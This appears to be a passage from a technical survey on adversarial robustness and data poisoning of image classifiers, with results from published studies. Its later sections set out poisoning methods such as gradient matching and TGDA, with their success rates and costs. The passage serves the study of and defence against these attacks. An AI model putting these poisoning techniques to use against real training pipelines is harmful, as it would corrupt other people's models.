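Mądry and colleagues tested whether PGD reaches very different losses when started from different random points around the same image. For each of five images from the MNIST and CIFAR-10 evaluation sets, they ran PGD from 100,000 such points, each time until the loss stopped rising. The final losses clustered tightly, without outliers, for both ordinary and adversarially trained networks, but were much lower for the adversarially trained ones.

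The searches found different perturbations. Their end points were about as far apart as two random points in the perturbation budget would be on average, and the angles between them were close to 90 degrees. On the straight line between two end points, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above the loss at a random point. The inner problem therefore has many local maxima with similar loss, and a single search seems to do about as well as thousands. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find much better maxima than PGD does.

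They conceded that isolated higher maxima might exist. The allowed perturbations of an MNIST image form a box with 2⁷⁸⁴ corners, about 10²³⁶, so 100,000 searches sample almost none of it. The searches also follow gradients of the same loss, so they could all miss the same perturbations. The clustering shows that restarting PGD raises the loss very little, but not how far that loss is from the true maximum.

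Even small differences in loss can decide whether an image is misclassified. For example, the MNIST network's robust accuracy was 93.2% against one search of 40 steps but 89.3% against 20 searches of 100 steps. The CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of clean images correctly. Its robust accuracy was 56.1% against FGSM, 50.0% against the seven-step attack used in training, and 45.8% against 20 steps. Each robust accuracy is only an upper limit on the network's true robustness, and the tightest limits from the 2017 tests are 89.3% on MNIST and 45.8% on CIFAR-10.

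Optimizing the outer problem also worked better than theory could guarantee. The loss on perturbed training examples fell steadily as long as the network was large enough. Very small MNIST networks trained against PGD ended up predicting the same class for every image, although ordinary training of the same networks gave accurate classifiers. The final adversarial loss fell as Mądry and colleagues repeatedly doubled the network's size. Their explanation is that a decision boundary has to bend more to keep a whole box around each image on the correct side than to separate only the images themselves.

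### Catastrophic overfitting

A learner that trains against FGSM can lower its training loss without becoming robust, by learning parameters for which the single step produces a harmless perturbation, as at δ = 0.3 in the one-pixel example. Mądry and colleagues saw this with large budgets, where their FGSM-trained networks fitted the narrow set of perturbations that FGSM produces and had no robustness to PGD. With small budgets, the loss was often close enough to linear for FGSM and PGD to find similar perturbations.

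Robey and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 with FGSM, and its accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack fell from 42.64% at its best checkpoint, the version saved at the most robust point in training, to 1.49% at the end. The final network classified 94.2% of FGSM-perturbed images correctly but only 75.4% of clean ones. FGSM uses the correct label to compute the perturbation, so the perturbation can reveal that label to the network.

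Researchers call this catastrophic overfitting. It matters because one-step training takes much less computation than multi-step training. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) had made one-step training competitive by introducing Fast-AT, which starts from a random perturbation, takes one step somewhat larger than the budget and projects the result back. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting and Advancing Fast Adversarial Training Through the Lens of Bi-Level Optimization*, found that Fast-AT's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 still fell sharply at budgets above 8/255 unless they stopped training early.

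Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) linked the collapse to how fast the gradient changes within the budget. Their measure, gradient alignment, is the cosine similarity between the gradients at an image and at a random point nearby. If the loss is linear within the budget, the alignment is 1 and a single step is enough. In the one-pixel example, the slope is 4 at δ = 0 and −8 at δ = 0.3, so the two gradients point in opposite directions. Alignment drops sharply when catastrophic overfitting sets in. Their method, Fast-AT-GA, adds a penalty that keeps alignment high.

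But high alignment doesn't seem to be enough for good training. When Zhang and colleagues trained a wide network with Fast-AT-GA at a budget of 16/255, its clean accuracy averaged 46% over ten runs, with a standard deviation of almost 14 points. They suggest that high alignment may be necessary to avoid the collapse but not sufficient. A second search step may be a simpler remedy. Two-step PGD training did not collapse in their tests. It had collapsed in Andriushchenko and Flammarion's, and Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to random starting points, which the earlier implementation lacked.

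### Robust overfitting

The second failure also affects training against a strong attack. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) reported that robust accuracy on test images peaks just after the learner first reduces its step size for θ, then falls as training continues. Robey and colleagues reproduced this with a ResNet-18, a standard image network, trained on CIFAR-10 against ten-step PGD. Its robust accuracy jumped at epoch 100, when the step size dropped, and declined over later epochs. Against a ten-step PGD attack, it was 46.74% at the best checkpoint and 39.90% at the last. Clean accuracy fell only from 83.71% to 83.21%, so a learner who monitored only clean accuracy would have missed the decline.

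In catastrophic overfitting, the training attack is too weak, and the model fails against a stronger one. In robust overfitting, the model loses robustness on new images even to the kind of attack it was trained against. The usual remedy for robust overfitting is early stopping, in which the learner measures robust accuracy on held-out images during training and keeps the best checkpoint.

### Different objectives for the attacker and the learner

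Robey and colleagues blame robust overfitting on the zero-sum formulation. In the earlier example with four classes, an attacker that maximised cross-entropy passed over a perturbation that would have caused an error. This mismatch between cross-entropy and classification error grows with the number of classes. With ten classes, the model can still be correct when it gives the correct class a probability of only 0.11, if one wrong class has 0.09 and the other eight have 0.10 each. The cross-entropy is then 2.21, so the attacker chooses this perturbation over one that gives the correct class 0.49 and a wrong class 0.51, which causes an error but has a cross-entropy of only 0.71.

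This choice might never arise in a real network, but Robey and colleagues also construct a linear classifier for which even exactly maximising cross-entropy fails to find an error. The classifier has two inputs and computes three scores, −x₂, −x₁ and x₁, the first of which is for the correct class. At the input (0, −1), the scores are 1, 0 and 0. With a Euclidean budget of 0.8, the perturbation that maximises cross-entropy is (0, 0.8). It lowers the correct score to 0.2 and leaves the other two at 0, so the classifier is still right. The perturbation (0.57, 0.57) gives scores of about 0.43, −0.57 and 0.57, so the classifier picks the third class. The cross-entropy is about 0.97 for the first perturbation and 0.92 for the second. Raising both wrong scores relative to the correct one increases cross-entropy, but an error requires only one of them to exceed it.

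Robey and colleagues therefore give the attacker a margin objective. Let sⱼ be the model's score for class j. The attacker looks for the perturbation and the wrong class that make sⱼ − s_y as large as possible, where y is the correct class. If the largest value is positive, the model makes an error. If it is negative, no permitted perturbation can cause one. The learner still minimises cross-entropy, because it needs a smooth upper bound on its errors:

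min over θ of (1/n) · Σᵢ ℓ(θ; xᵢ + δᵢ*, yᵢ), where δᵢ* maximises, over all permitted δ and all wrong classes j, sⱼ(xᵢ + δ) − s_yᵢ(xᵢ + δ)

The two players now optimise different functions, so this is a bilevel problem that isn't zero-sum.

The argument for changing the attacker's objective is sound, but Robey and colleagues overstate the problem when they claim that the usual formulation leaves the trained model without any guarantees. If the attacker could maximise cross-entropy exactly, the earlier upper limit on the robust error, the average worst-case loss divided by log 2, would still hold. The margin version gives a limit that is at least as tight, because its attacker finds an error whenever one exists and the cross-entropy at its perturbation can't exceed the maximum. Either limit is informative only when the average loss is below log 2, about 0.69, since an error rate can't exceed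 1.

### The BETA algorithm and its results

Robey and colleagues solve the attacker's problem with an algorithm called BETA (Best Targeted Attack). It runs a separate search for each wrong class. Each search starts at a random perturbation, takes gradient steps that increase the score of its target class relative to the correct one, and projects the result back into the budget after every step. BETA then keeps the perturbation with the largest margin. In BETA adversarial training (BETA-AT), the learner takes an ordinary gradient step on the cross-entropy at that perturbation.

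The main experiment used CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 and a perturbation budget of 8/255. It compared BETA-AT with FGSM training, PGD training and two variants of PGD training, TRADES and MART. TRADES adds a penalty for predictions that change under perturbation, and MART gives more weight to examples that the model misclassifies. For the best and last checkpoints, the table shows robust accuracy in per cent against ten-step PGD and the lowest robust accuracy under any of the five attacks in the test. The number after each method is how many search steps it uses.

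| Training method | PGD attack, best | PGD attack, last | Lowest of five, best | Lowest of five, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 42.64 | 1.49 | 40.30 | 0.00 |
| PGD, 10 | 46.74 | 39.90 | 43.64 | 39.45 |
| TRADES, 10 | 47.85 | 42.31 | 43.34 | 40.97 |
| MART, 10 | 49.08 | 41.12 | 44.81 | 41.12 |
| BETA-AT, 5 | 44.02 | 43.22 | 41.44 | 41.02 |
| BETA-AT, 10 | 45.67 | 45.39 | 44.32 | 44.12 |
| BETA-AT, 20 | 49.96 | 48.67 | 45.27 | 45.25 |

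BETA-AT is more stable than PGD training. With ten steps, its accuracy under the PGD attack falls by 0.28 points between the best and last checkpoints, while that of PGD training falls by 6.84. At the best checkpoints, though, PGD training is about a point ahead under that attack. BETA-AT leads by 0.68 points on the lowest accuracy across the five attacks, and its clean accuracy is also higher, at 85.37% compared with 83.71%. A learner that already uses early stopping would therefore gain little robustness from switching to BETA-AT, but one that can't spare held-out images for early stopping would gain several points.

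BETA-AT also requires significantly more computation than PGD training and TRADES, as Robey and colleagues acknowledge, because it runs a separate search for each wrong class. CIFAR-10 has nine wrong classes per image, so ten-step BETA takes 90 search steps where ten-step PGD takes ten. With 1,000 classes, BETA would need 999 searches per image. Robey and colleagues also derive a smoothed variant that uses all of these searches. It trains on the perturbations for every wrong class and gives more weight to those with larger margins.

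The extra searches make it hard to tell why robust overfitting disappears. Robey and colleagues conclude that an improper surrogate loss causes the overfitting, but BETA-AT changes both the attacker's objective and the amount of searching. PGD training with nine restarts per image would help separate the two explanations. The training results come from one dataset and one network, and the table doesn't show how much they vary across repeated runs.

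The evidence for BETA as a test-time attack is broader. On nine published robust networks for CIFAR-10, 30 steps of BETA gave accuracies within 0.17 points of those under AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks, and BETA was about five times faster on average. A targeted version of PGD with automatic step sizes did at least as well as BETA on every network with the same number of steps, but BETA needs only an off-the-shelf optimiser.

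### Fast-BAT and the implicit gradient

Because BETA-AT is no longer zero-sum, Danskin's theorem doesn't justify its update of θ. When θ changes, the attacker's best perturbation moves, and this can change the learner's loss. BETA-AT leaves that effect out, whereas Zhang and colleagues build their method, Fast Bilevel Adversarial Training (Fast-BAT), around it. The full derivative has two terms:

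dℓ/dθ = ∇_θ ℓ + (dδ*/dθ)ᵀ ∇_δ ℓ

The first term is the ordinary gradient with δ held fixed. The second contains the implicit gradient, dδ*/dθ, which measures how the attacker's response changes with θ. Their sum is a hypergradient like the one a poisoner uses, except that the learner is now the leader.

Zhang and colleagues start by asking what problem Fast-AT solves. They show that its single step is the exact solution of a simplified inner problem, in which the attacker's loss is a straight line whose slope is the sign of the gradient, plus a quadratic penalty on moving away from the starting point z. Small changes in θ almost never change a sign, so the implicit gradient is zero nearly everywhere. Fast-BAT uses the gradient itself in place of its sign:

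δ* = projection of z − (1/λ) · ∇_δ ℓ_atk(θ, z) onto the budget

Here ℓ_atk is the loss the attacker minimises, usually the negative of the training loss, and λ is the strength of the penalty. The perturbation now changes smoothly with θ, except when a pixel reaches the edge of the budget. Pixels at the edge stay there when θ changes slightly, so the formula for the implicit gradient sets their contribution to zero.

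A small example shows what the second, implicit term adds. Let the training loss be θδ with θ > 0, and let the attacker take one step of size α from δ = 0, so that δ* = αθ. As long as δ* is below ε, the learner's loss is αθ² and its slope is 2αθ. Holding δ fixed gives αθ, half the true slope, and the implicit term supplies the other half. Once δ* reaches ε, the loss is εθ, the slope is ε, and the implicit term is zero.

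In this example, the worst perturbation is always δ = ε, and the ordinary gradient is already correct at that point. Danskin's theorem gives the same result for any zero-sum game, where the attacker's loss is the negative of the learner's, if there is a single worst perturbation and the loss is smooth. In such games, the implicit term therefore only corrects for the error from a search that stops short of the maximum.

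The full formula also includes second derivatives of the attacker's loss with respect to the input. Zhang and colleagues set these to zero because ReLU networks are piecewise linear. In their test, including the second derivatives raised robust accuracy at 8/255 only from 48.83% to 49.13% and increased the time per epoch from 61 to 83 seconds.

They compared Fast-BAT with other methods that need little computation on CIFAR-10, using an 18-layer network, 20 epochs of training and early stopping. The table gives percentages averaged over ten runs. Robust accuracy is measured against 50-step PGD with ten restarts, and the budget is the same in training and testing.

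| Method | Clean, 8/255 | Robust, 8/255 | Clean, 16/255 | Robust, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-AT | 82.39 | 45.49 | 44.15 | 21.83 |
| Fast-AT-GA | 79.71 | 47.27 | 58.29 | 26.01 |
| PGD training, 2 steps | 81.97 | 44.62 | 68.04 | 24.30 |
| Fast-BAT | 79.97 | 48.83 | 68.16 | 27.69 |

Fast-BAT has the highest robust accuracy at both budgets, and at 16/255 it avoids the loss of clean accuracy that affects the other two fast methods. Its robust accuracy was also about 1.5 points higher than that of Fast-AT-GA on CIFAR-100, a version of the dataset with 100 classes, and on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced set of ImageNet photographs. Fast-BAT uses no explicit penalty for gradient alignment, but its alignment stayed close to that of Fast-AT-GA. It takes 61 seconds per epoch, compared with 23 for Fast-AT and 75 for Fast-AT-GA.

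It is less clear how much of this improvement comes from the implicit gradient, because Fast-BAT also drops the sign and takes a preliminary attack step to choose z. The implicit term has its own learning rate, and the settings for 8/255 give it about one two-hundredth of the weight it has in the derivative, so the method in the table is far from following the exact hypergradient. Zhang and colleagues introduced the separate rate to control errors in estimating the term from small batches, and they report that a suitable value helps to prevent catastrophic overfitting.

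Robey and colleagues object that Fast-BAT's problem is not strictly bilevel. In a bilevel problem the follower's objective depends only on the leader's choice, whereas here it also depends on the starting point z, which is random and changes between iterations. The objection is largely a matter of definition, because the learner could minimise its average loss over random starting points, each with its own well-defined inner problem. A more practical difficulty is that the formula for the implicit gradient treats z as fixed, even though the preliminary step computes z from the current model and z therefore changes with θ.

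### Solvers for constrained bilevel problems

The budget can also put kinks in the learner's loss. In the example with loss θδ, the slope of the learner's loss drops abruptly from 2ε to ε when δ* reaches the edge of the budget. An image has thousands of pixels that can each create a kink this way, but standard convergence proofs for gradient descent assume that the slope changes gradually.

Khanduri, Tsaknakis and colleagues (2025), in *A Doubly Stochastically Perturbed Algorithm for Linearly Constrained Bilevel Optimization*, handle the kinks with two kinds of randomness. Their algorithm, DS-BLO, adds a small random linear term to the attacker's objective and redraws it at every iteration. This shifts the kinks slightly, so the learner has zero probability of landing exactly on one, and the average over all the shifts is differentiable. Because the slope of that average can still change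 very quickly, the algorithm evaluates the gradient at a random point between the last two values of θ and combines it with a running average of earlier gradients.

DS-BLO provably approaches a point near which some weighted average of gradients is almost zero. The number of iterations grows roughly as 1/(τ⁴r), where τ is the permitted size of that average and r is the radius within which the algorithm may collect the gradients. Unlike some earlier guarantees, this one doesn't get worse as the number of parameters grows. However, the proof requires the attacker's problem to be strongly convex. For a neural network, it isn't unless the learner adds a strong enough penalty or, as in Fast-BAT, replaces the attacker's loss with a simple approximation.

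The experiments compare DS-BLO with PGD training, TRADES and two earlier bilevel solvers, [S]SIGD and Perturbed Inexact GD. [S]SIGD uses a single random shift throughout training, and its guarantee requires an assumption about the learner's loss that generally cannot be checked. Perturbed Inexact GD needs precise information about how strongly each constraint binds. The table shows the mean robust accuracy (%) of a ResNet-18 over five runs. For the two methods with an adjustable noise level, it shows the result at the best of three levels.

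| Dataset and budget | PGD training | TRADES | Perturbed Inexact GD | [S]SIGD | DS-BLO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 50.63 | 51.34 | 51.55 | 50.79 | 51.79 |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 32.31 | 33.39 | 33.75 | 32.73 | 33.99 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 27.39 | 28.49 | 28.19 | 28.13 | 28.83 |
| CIFAR-100, 16/255 | 15.33 | 16.68 | 16.66 | 15.63 | 15.46 |

DS-BLO beats TRADES by 0.3 to 0.6 points in three of the four settings and trails it by 1.2 points in the fourth. The lead at 16/255 on CIFAR-10 is uncertain, because Khanduri and colleagues give DS-BLO's best result as 33.99% in their table but 33.39% in their discussion, and the lower figure would tie with TRADES. The same noise level was best in all four settings, so the result doesn't depend on choosing a different level for each. But at the lowest noise level, DS-BLO's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 was 50.86%, below that of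 TRADES.

Khanduri and colleagues conclude that bilevel methods generally do better than other methods, but their table supports this only for the comparison with plain PGD training. [S]SIGD is less robust than TRADES in every setting, and Perturbed Inexact GD is more robust than TRADES in two settings and less robust in two. The theoretical case for DS-BLO is stronger, because it extends convergence guarantees to noisy, constrained problems without assuming that the learner's loss is well behaved.

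Gains of half a point are also small compared with the effect of changing the attack. In Robey and colleagues' tests, the best checkpoint from PGD training had a robust accuracy of 46.74% against ten-step PGD and 43.64% against ten-step BETA, a difference of about three points.

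## Experiments on poisoning neural networks

When θ is held fixed, the poisoner's objective has zero gradient with respect to P, so alternating ordinary gradient steps between the two players never changes the poison. The exact hypergradient formula is hard to apply to neural networks, so researchers approximate how changing P affects the trained θ.

### Back-gradient optimisation

The attacker can differentiate through the training steps themselves. Take the learner that estimates an average from nine zeros and one poisoned value p, and suppose it trains by gradient descent with a step size of 0.1. One step takes it from θ₀ to

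θ₁ = θ₀ − 0.1 · (2θ₀ − 0.2p) = 0.8θ₀ + 0.02p

The result contains p, so the attacker has a gradient to follow. θ₁ rises by 0.02 for each unit of p. This gradient is 0.036 after two training steps and 0.089 after ten, and it approaches the exact value, 0.1, with more steps. Computing the gradient through the training steps in this way is called unrolling. In this example, each extra step removes a fifth of the remaining error. Where the loss is nearly flat, training moves much more slowly, and a short unrolling misses most of the poison's effect.

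Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, unrolled between 60 and 200 steps. Ordinary backpropagation through that many steps would have to store every intermediate θ. Their method avoids this by running the training backwards:

1. Train for T steps and compute the gradient of V at the final θ.
2. Work out how the last step passed a change in P on to θ, and add the result to the hypergradient.
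3. Carry the gradient of V back through that step.
4. Undo the step to recover the previous θ, and return to step 2 until no steps are left.

Steps 2 and 3 use second derivatives only in products with a vector. For the Hessian H and a vector v, the attacker can estimate Hv as [∇L(θ + hv) − ∇L(θ)]/h for a small h, which takes two gradient computations. Running time grows in proportion to T, while the memory needed for θ stays constant.

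Their algorithm undoes a step only approximately. It adds back the gradient at the later θ, whereas exactly reversing plain gradient descent requires the gradient at the earlier θ. In the averaging example with p = 10, a step from θ = 0 leads to 0.2, and undoing it this way gives 0.04 rather than 0.

The attack worked well on small models. On MNIST, with 1,000 training images, up to 60 poisoned ones almost doubled the error of logistic regression. Muñoz-González and colleagues also attacked a convolutional network with more than 450,000 parameters, adding 10 poisoned images to 1,000 images of the digits 1, 5 and 6. The network's error rose slightly but not significantly, while the error of logistic regression rose from 2% to 4.3%. Muñoz-González and colleagues suggested that deep networks may be more resilient, at least in this simple case. The result is equally consistent with the hypergradient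 being too inaccurate to find effective poison for the network.

### Short unrolling over several models

A hypergradient that is accurate for one training run may be wrong for the next, because the attacker doesn't know the victim's random starting weights or the order of its training data. Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020) found in *MetaPoison* that poison optimised against a single network overfitted to that network at its current stage of training and failed to work on newly initialised ones.

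They therefore unrolled only two steps, but from each of 24 networks at different stages of training. The attacker averaged its loss over the 24 networks and updated the poison. Each network then trained for another epoch (one pass through the data), and a network that reached the last epoch started again from new random weights.

Huang and colleagues give two reasons for using so few steps. The approximation error falls exponentially with the number of steps under mild conditions, and numerical errors build up over long unrollings. But the approximation error can still be large after two steps, which capture only 36% of the true effect in the averaging example. The many starting points seem to matter more, because they favour poison that pushes in a useful direction at every stage of training.

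In the targeted attack on CIFAR-10, the attacker altered training images of one class, such as dogs, so that a network trained on them would classify a particular test image of a bird as a dog. The attacker could change each pixel by up to 8 on the 0–255 scale and also shift the colours slightly. With 1% of the 50,000 training images poisoned, the attack succeeded in 40–90% of cases, depending on the network and the pair of classes. Each success rate was measured over 60 networks trained from scratch, six for each of ten target images. Making 500 poisoned images took about 6 GPU-hours.

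These successes are consistent with the failed attack of 2017 because changing one prediction requires a small local bend in the decision boundary, whereas an indiscriminate attack has to raise the error on thousands of images.

### Gradient matching with a fixed model

The attack in *Witches' Brew* drops the learner's response altogether. The attacker takes one network trained on clean data, holds its θ fixed, and computes the gradient a that would teach the network the wrong label for the target image. It then alters the poisoned images until the sum of their own training gradients, g, points in nearly the same direction. The quantity it minimises is

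1 − (a · g) / (‖a‖ ‖g‖)

which is 0 when the two gradients point the same way. P appears directly in g, so the attacker has a gradient to follow without unrolling any training.

Suppose a = (1, 0) and g = (3, 4), so their cosine similarity is 0.6. If the learner takes a small step −ηg, the attacker's loss falls by about 3η, even though the step is chosen only to fit the poisoned images. The clean images also affect the update to θ, so the attacker's loss keeps falling only if the total training gradient stays aligned with a.

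The paper proves that if the steps are small enough and the alignment persists throughout training, the gradient of the attacker's loss goes to zero. However, the attacker enforces alignment at only one θ, and the victim passes through many others. In a test on CIFAR-10, the average alignment stayed positive throughout training on poisoned data and was negative on clean data, so the alignment did carry over to other values of θ.

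With 1% poison and a pixel budget of 16, gradient matching succeeded in 90% of trials against a ResNet-18, compared with 42.5% for MetaPoison. Success fell to 32.5% when the attacker ignored the victim's data augmentation (random shifts and flips of the training images). Applying the same kinds of transformation while optimising the poison raised success to 91.25%.

The method takes little compute because each update uses only the poisoned images and one set of parameters. It poisoned ImageNet, which has more than a million training images, in under four GPU-hours, while the researchers estimate that MetaPoison would have needed over 500 GPU-days. With 0.05% of the images poisoned and a pixel budget of 8, the attack succeeded 80% of the time against a ResNet-18 trained from scratch.

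Success rates like this one are averages over randomly chosen targets, in this case ten. An average of 80% could mean that the attack works four times out of five on every target, or that it always works on eight targets and never on the other two. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that such averages hide the true worst case and that evaluations should focus on the images that are hardest to poison. They predict which test images are easy or hard targets using only information from a clean model, and report that the predictions reliably separate the two. A defender could use the same predictions to give the most vulnerable images extra protection.

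### Total gradient descent ascent

Lu, Kamath and Yu returned to indiscriminate attacks in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*. Their method, total gradient descent ascent (TGDA), evaluates the exact hypergradient formula, −Cᵀ H⁻¹ ∇V, at the learner's current θ instead of waiting for training to converge. The attacker takes one step along this hypergradient, the learner takes 20 ordinary training steps, and the cycle repeats.

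The attacker avoids inverting H by solving Hv = ∇V iteratively with the conjugate gradient method. Lu, Kamath and Yu describe the result as unrolling with infinitely many steps. In the averaging example, this approach immediately gives the exact value of 0.1. The comparison with infinite unrolling is less exact for a neural network, because the conjugate gradient method is designed for losses that curve upwards in every direction, and a neural network's loss can curve downwards in some directions.

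Earlier attacks optimised poisoned points one at a time. This attack instead uses a second neural network that takes clean images with their labels and outputs poisoned versions, so one update changes all of them and the running time doesn't grow with κ. The images keep their original labels. Before the attack, the second network learns to reproduce its inputs, which makes the poisoned images resemble clean ones. Without that stage, the attack lowered a convolutional network's accuracy on MNIST by 0.41 points instead of 1.11.

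The table compares the four approximations. The costs come from different tasks and hardware, so they show only the rough scale.

| Method | What it keeps | What it drops | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Back-gradient | The poison's effect over 60–200 training steps | Later training and other starting weights | 2,153 hours for a convolutional network on MNIST |
| MetaPoison | The effect over two steps, averaged over 24 networks | Slower effects on θ | 6 GPU-hours for 500 CIFAR-10 images |
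| Gradient matching | The direction in which the poison pushes one trained network | Every change in θ | Under 4 GPU-hours on ImageNet |
| TGDA | The slope and curvature of the training loss at the current θ | Changes in curvature as θ moves | 75 hours for a convolutional network on MNIST |

### Damage and running time

For the main experiments, Lu, Kamath and Yu set κ to 3%, so the attacker added 1,260 poisoned images to the 42,000 MNIST images used for training. They kept another 18,000 images for the attacker's validation loss. After each attack, they trained a new model from scratch on the clean and poisoned data and measured its test accuracy. The table gives the fall in accuracy on MNIST in percentage points, with the attack's running time in hours in brackets. The small network has three layers.

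| Attack | Logistic regression | Small network | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label flips | 1.52 (0) | 0.05 (0) | 0.01 (0) |
| Min-max | 2.55 (0.7) | −0.03 (13) | −0.42 (63) |
| Min-max with a target θ | 2.79 (19) | 0.22 (73) | 0.06 (246) |
| Back-gradient | 2.53 (27) | 0.37 (239) | 0.09 (2,153) |
| TGDA | 2.79 (1.1) | 1.50 (15) | 1.11 (75) |

TGDA is the only attack here that noticeably damages the convolutional network. It lowered accuracy by 1.11 points, which more than doubled the error rate, from 0.87% to 1.98%. Lu, Kamath and Yu say that TGDA runs at least ten times faster than earlier attacks. This is true of the back-gradient attack, which took about 90 days on the convolutional network, but plain min-max was slightly faster than TGDA on every model.

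On CIFAR-10, TGDA lowered the accuracy of a small convolutional network by 4.29 points and that of a ResNet-18 by 5.54, from 94.95% to 89.41%. MetaPoison lowered accuracy by 1.13 and 2.05 points, but it was designed for targeted attacks. The ResNet-18 attack took 162 hours even though the researchers split the data into eight parts and ran them on separate GPUs. They concede that their method still requires a lot of computation for deeper networks and datasets the size of ImageNet.

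### Order of moves and choice of objective

Lu, Kamath and Yu then used a different game but kept TGDA as the basic method. The table shows the fall in accuracy on MNIST, again in percentage points with κ = 3%.

| Game | Logistic regression | Small network | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker leads | 2.79 | 1.50 | 1.11 |
| Learner leads | 2.56 | 1.06 | 0.47 |
| Zero-sum | 0.02 | −0.03 | −0.42 |

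The attack is weaker on all three models when the learner moves first. Lu, Kamath and Yu conclude that a model is more robust if the defender moves first. However, their protocol ends by training a new model on the finished poison, so the learner seems to have the last move in either case. The comparison may therefore show only that poison is less effective when it is optimised under the wrong order of moves.

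In the zero-sum game, the attacker maximises the training loss, which can reward poison that does no harm. The negative figures mean that the two networks became slightly more accurate after training on the poison. These figures are identical to those for the min-max attack in the earlier table, so they may come from the same runs and shouldn't count as independent evidence. For logistic regression, the min-max attack lowered accuracy by 2.55 points, while the zero-sum version of TGDA lowered it by 0.02. The objective alone can't explain that difference, because both attacks use a zero-sum objective. The min-max attack can also choose the labels of its points, whereas TGDA leaves them unchanged.

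### Signs that the attacks were not optimal

TGDA's best result is only a lower bound on the possible damage, and a transfer test shows that the bound was too low. When Lu, Kamath and Yu trained logistic regression on the poison they had optimised against the convolutional network, accuracy fell by 3.22 points, compared with 2.79 for poison optimised against logistic regression itself. TGDA had therefore missed a stronger attack on logistic regression, even though the model is simple and convex and the attacker had full knowledge of it.

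More computation also made the attack more damaging. When the attacker took 20 steps for each learner step, instead of one for every 20 learner steps, the damage rose from 2.79 to 3.06 points for logistic regression and from 1.50 to 1.71 for the small network, but the attack took ten times as much computation. When the learner didn't retrain during the attack, the damage was only 0.05 and 0.02 points.

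Cold starts, which reset the learner's parameters before each poison update, weakened the attack on all three models. On the convolutional network, the damage fell from 1.11 to 0.80 points. The final model always trains from scratch, so warm starts don't inflate these figures.

Lu, Kamath and Yu also ran the back-gradient attack and an older attack on support vector machines on the MNIST digits 1 and 7, and found that both did less damage as the training set grew, with κ fixed at 3%. A larger training set doesn't have to weaken an attack at fixed κ, since the average of 18 zeros and two 10s equals the average of nine zeros and one 10. A larger set may constrain the decision boundary more tightly, or the attacks may be worse at coordinating many points. In either case, results from 1,000 training images can't be assumed to hold for the full dataset.

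### Tests against defences

Lu, Kamath and Yu tested the MNIST poison against defences that remove suspicious training examples. Sever computes each example's training gradient, finds the direction in which these gradients vary most, and removes the outliers along it. Removing 3% of the examples this way reduced the fall in accuracy from 2.79 to 2.13 percentage points for logistic regression, from 1.50 to 1.32 for the small network and from 1.11 to 0.98 for the convolutional network. Lu, Kamath and Yu call this reduction significant, but most of the damage remained. Removing the examples with the highest loss reduced the fall by only 0.01 percentage points for each of the two networks.

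MaxUp makes several randomly perturbed copies of each training example and trains on the copy with the highest loss, so it is a crude form of adversarial training. It left the damage at 2.77, 1.50 and 1.11 points, almost the same as without a defence. MaxUp encourages stable predictions around each training example, including the poisoned ones, but it doesn't reduce the poisoned examples' influence on θ.

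The attacker didn't adapt to any of these defences. An attacker who expected Sever could add a penalty for poisoned gradients that stand out, so the experiments may overestimate Sever's modest benefit.

Defences were little more effective against targeted poison. In *Witches' Brew*, the poisoned images were so similar to clean ones in the network's internal representation that filters did little better than guessing. Differentially private training, which adds noise to the gradients to limit the influence of any one example, reduced the attack's success rate to below 15% only when it also lowered validation accuracy on CIFAR-10 by more than 20 points.

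### Attacks towards chosen parameters

An attacker can first choose a harmful θ, as in Mei and Zhu's attack, and then search for poisoned data that makes the learner arrive at it. This search no longer involves the validation loss.

Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence*, poison convex models by adding one point at a time. In each round, the attacker trains a model on the data so far, finds the point whose loss under that model most exceeds its loss under the target model, and adds that point to the poison.

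Suppose a learner averages 18 zeros, poisoned values must lie between −10 and 10, and the target is θ = 1. The first estimate is 0. The value 10 has the largest excess loss, with a loss of 100 under the current estimate and 81 under the target. Adding it moves the estimate to 10/19, about 0.53. The next choice is 10 again, which moves the estimate to 20/20 = 1.

Suya and colleagues prove that if the learner uses a convex loss and a suitable penalty on the weights, the largest excess loss at any point shrinks roughly as (log T)/T, where T is the number of poisoned points. They also prove a lower bound on the number of poisoned points needed to reach a given target. In the example, any attack needs at least two points to reach θ = 1, because a single value of 10 moves the average only to 0.53.

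Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, turn this idea into a minimum poison fraction. Training can settle at a target θ only if the gradients of the clean and poisoned data cancel there:

∇L(θ; D) + κ · ∇L(θ; P) = 0

If a single poisoned point can have an arbitrarily large gradient in any direction, any κ above zero is enough. Lu and colleagues show that this is the case for least-squares regression with unlimited inputs. Logistic regression is different. A poisoned point with margin t under the target contributes −t/(1 + eᵗ) to the gradient along θ, and this is never lower than about −0.28, which it reaches at a margin of about 1.28. Points with larger margins already fit the target too well to pull on it strongly. The gradients can therefore cancel only if

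κ ≥ θ · ∇L(θ; D) / 0.28

Below this threshold, no poison can produce the target, however cleverly the attacker searches. Computing the threshold requires no training.

A one-feature example shows how much the threshold depends on the target. Suppose every clean example has a feature equal to its label, +1 or −1, so any negative weight misclassifies all of them. For a target weight of −1, the threshold is a κ of about 2.6, or 2.6 poisoned points for each clean one. For a target weight of −0.01, which makes the same mistakes, the threshold is only 0.018, but the poisoned points need feature values of about 128. If their feature values must stay between −1 and 1, like those of the clean data, the −0.01 target requires a κ of 1.01.

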